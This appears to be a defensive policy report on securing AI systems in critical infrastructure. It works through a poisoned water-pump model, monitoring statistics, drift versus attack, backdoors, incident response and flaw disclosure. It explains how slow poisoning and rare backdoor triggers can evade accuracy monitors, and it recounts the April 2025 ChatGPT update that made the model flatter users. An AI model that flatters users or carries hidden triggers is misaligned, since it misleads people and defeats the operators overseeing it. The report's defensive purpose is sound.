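|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | −10 | 75 | 65 | 55 |
| 4 | −20 | 85 | 75 | 55 |
| 5 | −25 | 90 | 80 | 55 |
| 6 | −30 | 95 | 85 | 55 |

In the first design, the model writes each setting directly to the pump controller without human approval. The operator's screen shows the far end exactly on target. A main breaks in the sixth week. The attacker could also have ignored the sensor and broken into the model's server. That server has permission to write to the controller, so the attacker could have ordered 95 psi on the first night.

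In the second design, the model runs on the business network and receives its readings through a data diode. It shows its recommendation to an operator, who types in the setting. The diode does not block the poisoned data, because it passes false readings as well as true ones, so the model makes the same mistake and recommends the same settings. But neither the model nor anyone who takes over its server can send a command to the pumps.

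The operator now has a chance to notice the error, but might miss it if the recommended pressure rises by 5 psi a week instead of jumping from 65 to 95 psi. The screen should compare each recommendation with a fixed baseline, such as the setting on the same date last year, instead of last week's setting. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. In week 4, for example, a worker who put a gauge on a hydrant at the far end would read 75 psi when the sensor reported 55.

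Even if the operator approves every change, a relief valve at the pump station would open at 90 psi and let the excess water out. A spring sets that pressure, so no one can change it over a network. The valve would open in the fifth week, before any main broke, and the spilled water would alert the staff.

The valve would also have protected the main in the first design. A utility that can afford only one of these safeguards should probably buy the valve, because it works whether the problem comes from a poisoned model, a broken sensor or a tired operator. In *AI Guardrails #3*, Bochman recommends basing AI safety at water utilities on a similar idea called cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers design a plant so that a digital failure can do only limited physical damage.

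However, a setting of 80 psi would waste electricity and worsen leaks without opening the relief valve. The attacker could also make the sensor read 30 psi too high. The model would then recommend 35 psi at the station, leaving an actual pressure of 25 psi at the far end. That could weaken the flow from fire hydrants, and if the pressure fell much further, dirty groundwater could seep in through leaks. The utility therefore also needs to enforce a minimum pressure, for example with a pressure switch wired directly to the pump that returns control to the old timer if pressure at the station falls below 50 psi.

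### How much AI is in use, and what has gone wrong

Homeland Security said in 2024 that AI was already helping to stabilize power grids, according to Government Technology. CISA reports that equipment makers are building in models that predict how a grid's frequency will change. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, write that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid and keeping transport safe. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. They compare the trend to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with.

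These accounts show that AI is spreading, but public figures on how many plants let a model control equipment are hard to find. The federal risk assessments that the GAO found incomplete don't provide them. All 17 assessments listed uses of AI, but the GAO didn't say which findings applied to which sector.

The best-documented recent attacks didn't depend on AI in the plants. In 2026, attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and was not separated from other networks. The OT Cyber Coalition cites CISA warnings that attackers now use AI-written scripts against industrial controllers. AI therefore makes it more urgent to fix old weaknesses, even at plants that don't use AI.

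There is no well-documented public case of an attacker fooling a model that was running power, water or transport equipment. Such attacks may be rare, or utilities may not be able to recognize them. CISA asks owners to log an AI's actions under a separate identity. Without such logs, an investigator might blame a burst water main on an old pipe instead of the AI. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) argues that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor its control networks. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells such monitoring, but the concern is reasonable. For now, the case for CISA's principles rests mostly on engineering judgment and on attacks that researchers have demonstrated in other settings.

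### The 2024 Homeland Security documents

The Department of Homeland Security published two broader documents before CISA's principles. The first was its *Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* of April 26, 2024. Digital Policy Alert traces the guidelines to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They cover attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how AI is designed or run. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists relying too much or too little on AI among these failures.

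The department organized its advice under four headings from NIST's risk framework: govern, map, measure and manage (ADMIN Magazine, *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). For the pump model, the utility might put one person in charge, write down what the model does and what could go wrong, track how often its settings are wrong, and fix the most dangerous problems first. According to Duo, the guidelines also tell owners to find out where they depend on AI vendors and agree on who will handle which risks.

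The second document, the November 2024 *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, proposes voluntary duties for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. If the pump model ran in the cloud, the cloud company and the developer would each have duties alongside the utility. The framework fits secure by design better than a document written only for operators, but a small utility has no way to make the cloud company and the developer carry out their duties.

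The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) does not appear to have withdrawn or reaffirmed either document, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidelines in January 2025. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then closed the AI Safety and Security Board, which had helped with the framework. The department had meant the framework to be a "living document", according to Zupan's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024), but nobody seems to be updating it. Neither document is on the long list of further resources in CISA's 2025 principles.

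Both were voluntary, so their status does not affect anyone's legal duties. Their advice about vendors is still sensible, but a utility with time to read only one document should choose the 2025 principles, which are newer and deal directly with physical equipment.

### Small utilities and approval by habit

One objection to the principles is that small utilities can't afford to follow them. CISA wants the chief executive, the head of cybersecurity, and experts in AI, office computing and industrial equipment to help govern the AI, but a utility with four employees may have nobody in most of these roles. CISA also wants realistic test equipment and regular attack tests. It lists BP, five technology companies and some unnamed Australian infrastructure organizations as contributors, so small American utilities may have had little input.

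CISA's best advice is that a utility doesn't have to use AI, and that owners should consider whether they have the capacity to maintain an AI system before they adopt one. Many small utilities won't. Those that go ahead can rely on a vendor's security audits if the vendor supplies proof, but CISA doesn't say which steps matter most when a utility can't do them all. A reasonable minimum for the pump model, requiring no machine learning expert, would be the outgoing-only data feed, an operator who types in the settings, the old timer as a fallback, and hardware limits on high and low pressure.

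A small utility should also fix its ordinary security before it adds AI. In 2026 CISA urged water systems to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*. Disconnecting them costs far less than testing a model and addresses a weakness attackers already use.

Outside help is becoming harder for infrastructure operators to get. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reported in September that the agency is cutting back services for them after budget cuts. CISA's strategic plan, published the following month, mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for hands-on help for smaller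 systems, with federal support, which would probably help a four-person utility more than another document would.

The other objection is that operators will approve whatever the model recommends. Suppose it recommends a new setting every hour and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The operator will see a dangerous one about every six weeks, after hundreds of good ones, and by then will have come to see checking as a waste of time. The problem may be worst for junior operators, who are the least able to tell when the guidance is wrong, yet West Yost lists round-the-clock "expert" guidance for them among AI's attractions.

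CISA warns that staff may rely too much on AI and lose the skills to run equipment by hand. It recommends training, clear written procedures and models that explain their outputs. Explanations wouldn't help much against the poisoned sensor. If the model raised the pressure because false readings at the far end had been falling, its explanation could be accurate, and a conscientious operator might find it convincing. CISA says it is an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT.

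The utility can make checking easier by having the model propose one schedule a day instead of 24 separate settings. It can also occasionally insert an obviously wrong schedule, with the hardware limits in place, and record whether the operator catches it. To stay in practice, operators could schedule the pumps themselves one day a week with the model switched off. This would cost at most a seventh of the $10,000 to $30,000 a year that the model saves compared with the timer.

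## Monitoring a running system and responding to incidents

An operator who sees a model's advice every day may not notice it slowly getting worse, so the owner also needs records and measurements that don't depend on anyone's attention. US agencies tell owners to collect these but give little help in interpreting them. The May 2025 data guidance from the NSA and its partners gives a simple rule that gradual change suggests data drift and sudden change suggests an attack, but an attacker can easily evade it by making changes gradually.

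The lack of clear advice reflects an immature field. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three NIST workshops with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, often didn't know what to measure, and were unsure what to do when they found something odd.

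### What to record

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each input, including documents the model looked up | Whether it contained a trigger or hidden instructions |
| Each output, and what a person or program did with it | Which decisions to check again |
| The model version, including hashes of the weights and settings | When the model changed |
| Who used, altered or retrained the model | Whether to suspect an employee or a stolen account |
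| The data added at each retraining | Where bad examples came from |

The benefits agency has to save its summarizer's outputs because a language model may not give the same answer twice. If the agency used a commercial model over the internet, it couldn't hash the weights, and the vendor might update the model without much notice. The agency could then record the version name the vendor reports and rerun the same 200 old claims every week. A large change in the answers would suggest the vendor had changed something.

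Rao and colleagues found that logs tend to be scattered when a system runs on many servers. If each claim had one number that appeared in every log, investigators could follow the claim from the claimant's letter to the final decision. The agency should also keep the logs for longer than it might take to discover a slow attack, which could be months.

### Setting a baseline and an alarm

Suppose reviewers check 400 randomly chosen summaries a week and mark each one right or wrong. In the first ten weeks, 95% are right, and the agency uses that as its baseline. The sample has to be random, and user complaints are a poor substitute because, as one workshop participant pointed out, unhappy people may be the only ones who respond.

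Even if the model never changes, the weekly result will vary by chance. The usual size of that variation is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05/400) ≈ 0.011

Here p is the baseline accuracy and n is the number of cases checked. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. A common choice is to raise an alarm when accuracy falls by more than three standard errors ("three sigma"), here about 3.3 points, to below 91.7%. Reviewers expect 20 wrong summaries a week and raise the alarm at 34.

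An alarm at this level would sound by chance in only about 0.2% of weeks, or once in nine years. But if accuracy fell to 92%, the alarm would have only about a 38% chance of sounding in any given week. That chance would rise to about 86% if accuracy fell to 90%.

The agency could add an earlier warning at 29 wrong summaries in a week, which chance alone would produce in about 3% of weeks. Someone would then read the wrong summaries and look for a pattern. If the count reached 34, the agency would stop relying on the model until it knew more. The agency could also pool 12 weeks of results, which would lower the three-sigma threshold to about 0.9 points but take three months.

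Checking 400 summaries a week at ten minutes each takes 67 hours of staff time. Halving the threshold to 1.6 points would require checking four times as many, which would take 267 hours a week.

An agency can judge a summary on the day the model writes it, but the owner of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead has to wait a month to learn whether a prediction was right. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, correct answers are often late, costly or unavailable. Owners can still watch the inputs and outputs for unusual changes, as NSA recommends. For example, an owner could investigate if the share of generators the model flags doubles in a month, though the doubling alone wouldn't show whether the model had become less accurate.

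### Drift or attack

When accuracy falls, the owner has to work out why. NSA says that slow changes are more likely to be drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to come from an attacker, because attackers often want large effects quickly.

The agencies say a gradual decline in performance is more likely to be drift than poisoning. They are probably right, because the world changes constantly and poisoning seems to be rare. But if one gradual decline in 100 is an attack, staff who always assume drift will miss every gradual attack, even though they will be right 99% of the time. Attackers can also read the guidance and choose to go slowly.

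#### Slow poisoning

Suppose the benefits agency retrains its summarizer every week on summaries that employees have corrected, and a dishonest employee submits bad corrections that lower accuracy by a quarter of a point a week. If the agency compares each week with the average of the previous four, it will see a gap of only about 0.6 points. That is far too small to trigger the alarm, so the employee could continue for a year.

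If the agency instead compares each week with the original 95%, the alarm has about a 60% chance of sounding by the tenth week, which is a good reason to keep a fixed baseline. But staff who then look at the chart will see a smooth decline, and under the rule they will probably call it drift. NSA recommends treating drift by regularly retraining on the latest data. Here, that data contains the bad corrections, so retraining would make the problem worse.

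#### Sudden faults

The rule can also misclassify an accident as an attack. If the city water utility's far-end pressure sensor suddenly starts to read zero, the change is as abrupt and large as possible, but the most likely cause is a broken sensor or a dead battery.

NSA's first example of drift doesn't fit its rule. In the example, a data source switches from miles to kilometers, but the model's training data doesn't reflect the change. Every distance value would suddenly rise by about 60%, which would count as a probable attack under the rule.

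#### Better checks

A few simple checks are more informative than the speed of the change.

| Check | Drift | Broken sensor or software change | Poisoned retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an older copy of the model on this week's cases | Usually does no better than the current model | Usually does no better | Often does better |
| Compare inputs with an independent measurement | They agree | They often disagree | They disagree if the attacker falsified readings |
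| Trace the unusual data to its source | Usually many unrelated sources | Usually one device or update | Often one account, supplier or website |

The first check is probably the most useful one for a model that its owner retrains. If the world has changed, an earlier version trained on older data should do no better than the current one. If the earlier version does clearly better, something went wrong in the retraining. The check takes little work to set up because the owner should already have kept every version, but reviewers have to decide which answers are right without relying on the suspect data.

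None of these checks is conclusive. The older copy may contain the same poisoned data, and an attacker with ten accounts can look like ten unrelated sources. Drift and an attack can also happen at the same time. Staff should therefore treat any unexplained decline, even a smooth one, as a possible attack until they have traced the data.

### Backdoors and average accuracy

Accuracy monitoring is almost useless against a rare backdoor. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger and the model gets every one of those wrong, average accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. To detect a fall that small at three sigma, the agency would have to check about 43 million summaries, which would take roughly 2,000 years at 400 a week.

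The weekly sample would include a triggered case only about twice a year, and that case would look like just another of the usual 20 mistakes. So reviewers need to read the mistakes as well as count them. If one bad summary came from a letter with a strange string of characters, they can search the full input log for the same string. At 10,000 claims a week, the search might find about 50 other cases from the past year.

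The agency can also monitor the consequences of the model's output. An ordinary program could compare each summary with the claimant's wage records and flag any that leave out reported income. This check works whatever the trigger is, but it catches only harms that somebody thought of in advance.

Running a second model from a different maker could also help, since the two are unlikely to share a backdoor. NSA recommends combining several models so that one poisoned model affects only a minority of the votes. But if two models are each 95% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, one will be right and the other wrong on about 9.5% of cases, or 950 a week in this example. The agency could limit its review to the disagreements that would change a decision.

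To catch leaks, the agency could plant *honeytokens*, which are fictitious data that no one has a legitimate reason to use. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) includes them as an option for agencies with advanced defenses. The benefits agency might add an invented claimant to its database and raise an alarm if that person's Social Security number appeared in an output or outgoing message. This could expose a hijacked agent or a dishonest employee, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that made the model recommend approving false claims.

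### The response, in order

Suppose the alarm sounds in the tenth week of the dishonest employee's campaign. The agency should take six steps.

1. Isolate the model. Staff send new claims to people and cut the model's connections. They also stop the weekly retraining, which would add more poison. They leave the server switched on, because turning it off would erase any evidence in its memory.
2. Preserve the evidence. They copy the weights, settings, logs and training data, and record a hash of each copy so they can later show that nobody altered it. They do this before reinstalling anything.
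3. Return to a verified model. The latest backup is the wrong choice here because it contains nine weeks of bad corrections. Staff need a version from before the decline, and should check its hash and repeat the security tests. If they can't find one they trust, people keep doing the work.
4. Find the cause. Staff check the weights against the approved hash to see whether somebody swapped the file. If the hash matches, they turn to the data. They can retrain trial models with half of the suspect sources left out and see which half restores the accuracy. With 16 sources and one culprit, this takes four rounds.
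5. Retrain without the bad data, starting from weights that it never affected, and test the result as a new model.
6. Report what happened to the people affected and to the authorities, and correct the damage.

The sixth step could take the longest. The model summarized 10,000 claims a week, or 100,000 over those ten weeks, and about 1,400 more of the summaries were wrong than usual. The logs record which claims the model handled but not which summaries were wrong, so the agency might start with the claims it denied.

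A water utility's first step should instead be to return the pumps to the old timer schedule immediately, even if that destroys some evidence.

### Why a poisoned model can't be patched

Patching the code doesn't repair a model that has already learned from poisoned data, because the damage is in the model's weights. Deleting the data from the training set doesn't change those weights either.

Subtracting a single amount from a trained model's weights can't undo the effect of a bad training example. That method works for an average, where anyone who knows the value of a false reading can subtract it and recalculate. But a model learns in many small steps, each starting from the weights left by the step before, so a bad example changes the weights and therefore the effect of every later example.

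Researchers are working on *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining from scratch. It is usually approximate, and an owner who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't fully test whether the backdoor is gone. NSA notes that its advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones works only during training. More training may weaken a backdoor, as earlier experiments found, but retraining from clean weights is safer.

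The drone company might retrain its vehicle classifier over a weekend, but retraining a large language model can cost many millions of dollars. Customers of the large model have to wait for its maker to retrain it. In the meantime, they can block known triggers and remove the model's access to accounts or equipment. These measures are much less reliable than a patch because an attacker may have another trigger.

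### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is one of the best-documented cases of a company going through most of these steps. The failure came from training, not an attack, so OpenAI couldn't fix it the way it would fix ordinary software.

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on April 25. The model soon began to flatter users and agree with them too readily, and some people posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI had missed the problem before release. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

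The company watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's written instructions, which reduced the problem quickly without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published a first explanation on April 29 and a fuller one on May 2. It had made several changes to the training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these appear to have weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The company said it would test for flattery before future releases and give more weight to testers' concerns. It trained GPT-5, released that August, to flatter less.

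The quick recovery depended on OpenAI having a working earlier version. Anyone with an account could rate answers, so attackers might try to push a model in a chosen direction by coordinating their ratings. If they did so slowly, the result could look like a change in users' tastes.

### The federal playbooks

Civilian agencies already have general procedures for responding to cyberattacks. In November 2021, CISA published one playbook for incidents and another for vulnerabilities. The incident playbook covers preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a review afterward. Much of it applies to AI systems, including the requirements that agencies record what normal activity looks like before an incident, test their containment plans, and arrange how they will collect evidence.

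The incident playbook applies only to confirmed malicious activity that is, or might still prove to be, a major incident, and it excludes incidents that appear to result only from unintentional behavior. An unexplained fall in a model's accuracy therefore seems to fall outside its scope until someone finds an attacker. Finding one could take weeks with an AI system, and staff who follow the rule about gradual change may never look. An agency should write its own procedure for this period, which could simply be the first three steps above.

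The vulnerability playbook has a similar gap because it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If a researcher found a backdoor in the summarizer before any attacker had exploited it, the playbook wouldn't apply.

Both playbooks also cover systems that contractors run for civilian agencies, but neither covers national security systems. Technology suppliers with agency contracts must promptly report incidents to the agency and to CISA. Federal law separately requires agencies to notify Congress of a major incident within seven days.

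CISA's incident playbook follows the phases in a 2012 NIST guide. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide in April 2025, so CISA had reason to update its playbooks even before the Action Plan called for versions that cover AI. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training and testing.

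### The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook

CISA's January 2025 playbook on AI covers sharing information rather than repairing a system. CISA wrote it after two tabletop exercises in 2024, with help from about 150 specialists in government, industry and allied countries. Under the playbook, companies can report voluntarily and mark a report to limit who else sees it. CISA can then check the report, compare it with others and warn organizations at risk.

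The playbook's reporting process would be a sensible place to start if the maker of a widely used model found a backdoor, especially since the AI-ISAC has not publicly launched. But the playbook leaves out AI safety problems that aren't cybersecurity issues, so a company that doesn't yet know whether its model was poisoned or just badly trained may not know whether to report it there. Participants in NIST's workshops had the same difficulty. One asked where to report a model's behavior as opposed to a traditional security flaw, and said the answer was "unclear still".

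The playbook also relies on the legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A stopgap keeps these protections in place only until December 11, 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. If Congress lets them lapse, companies can still send reports, but their lawyers will have a stronger case against doing so. Workshop participants told NIST that companies already had little incentive to report incidents.

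### Cataloguing and disclosing AI flaws

No single catalogue covers everything that can go wrong with an AI system.

| Catalogue | What it records | How an owner can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | Flaws in particular products, each with its own number | Find out which versions to fix |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | General types of weakness, including one for prompt injection | Tell developers and testers what to look for |
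| MITRE ATLAS | Methods of attacking AI, with case studies | Choose realistic attacks for a red team |
| Public AI incident databases | Reported failures and harms | Learn what has gone wrong elsewhere |

The CVE system works well when the flaw is in software around the model. In June 2025, for example, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could let an attacker extract a user's data by sending an email. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

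Flaws in a model itself fit the CVE system less well. A CVE entry normally names a product and the affected versions, but one hostile prompt may work 5% of the time on models from four companies. There may also be no corrected version to recommend. Incident databases can record such a problem, but Rao and colleagues report that the databases use different criteria and rely heavily on news coverage. A poisoned model at a small utility would probably never appear in one.

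Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately and give it time, often 90 days, to release a patch before they publish. That may be too short for an AI developer that has to find the bad training data and train a replacement model. The developer also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Owners of those copies need a backdoor's trigger to search their logs for past attacks, but publishing the trigger lets anyone use it against them.

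The researcher could first publish the hashes of the affected weights and advise owners to withdraw the model, then release the trigger a few weeks later. The hashes would not match copies that somebody had compressed or trained further. Owners of those copies would learn of the danger only if they had an accurate bill of materials showing which model theirs came from.
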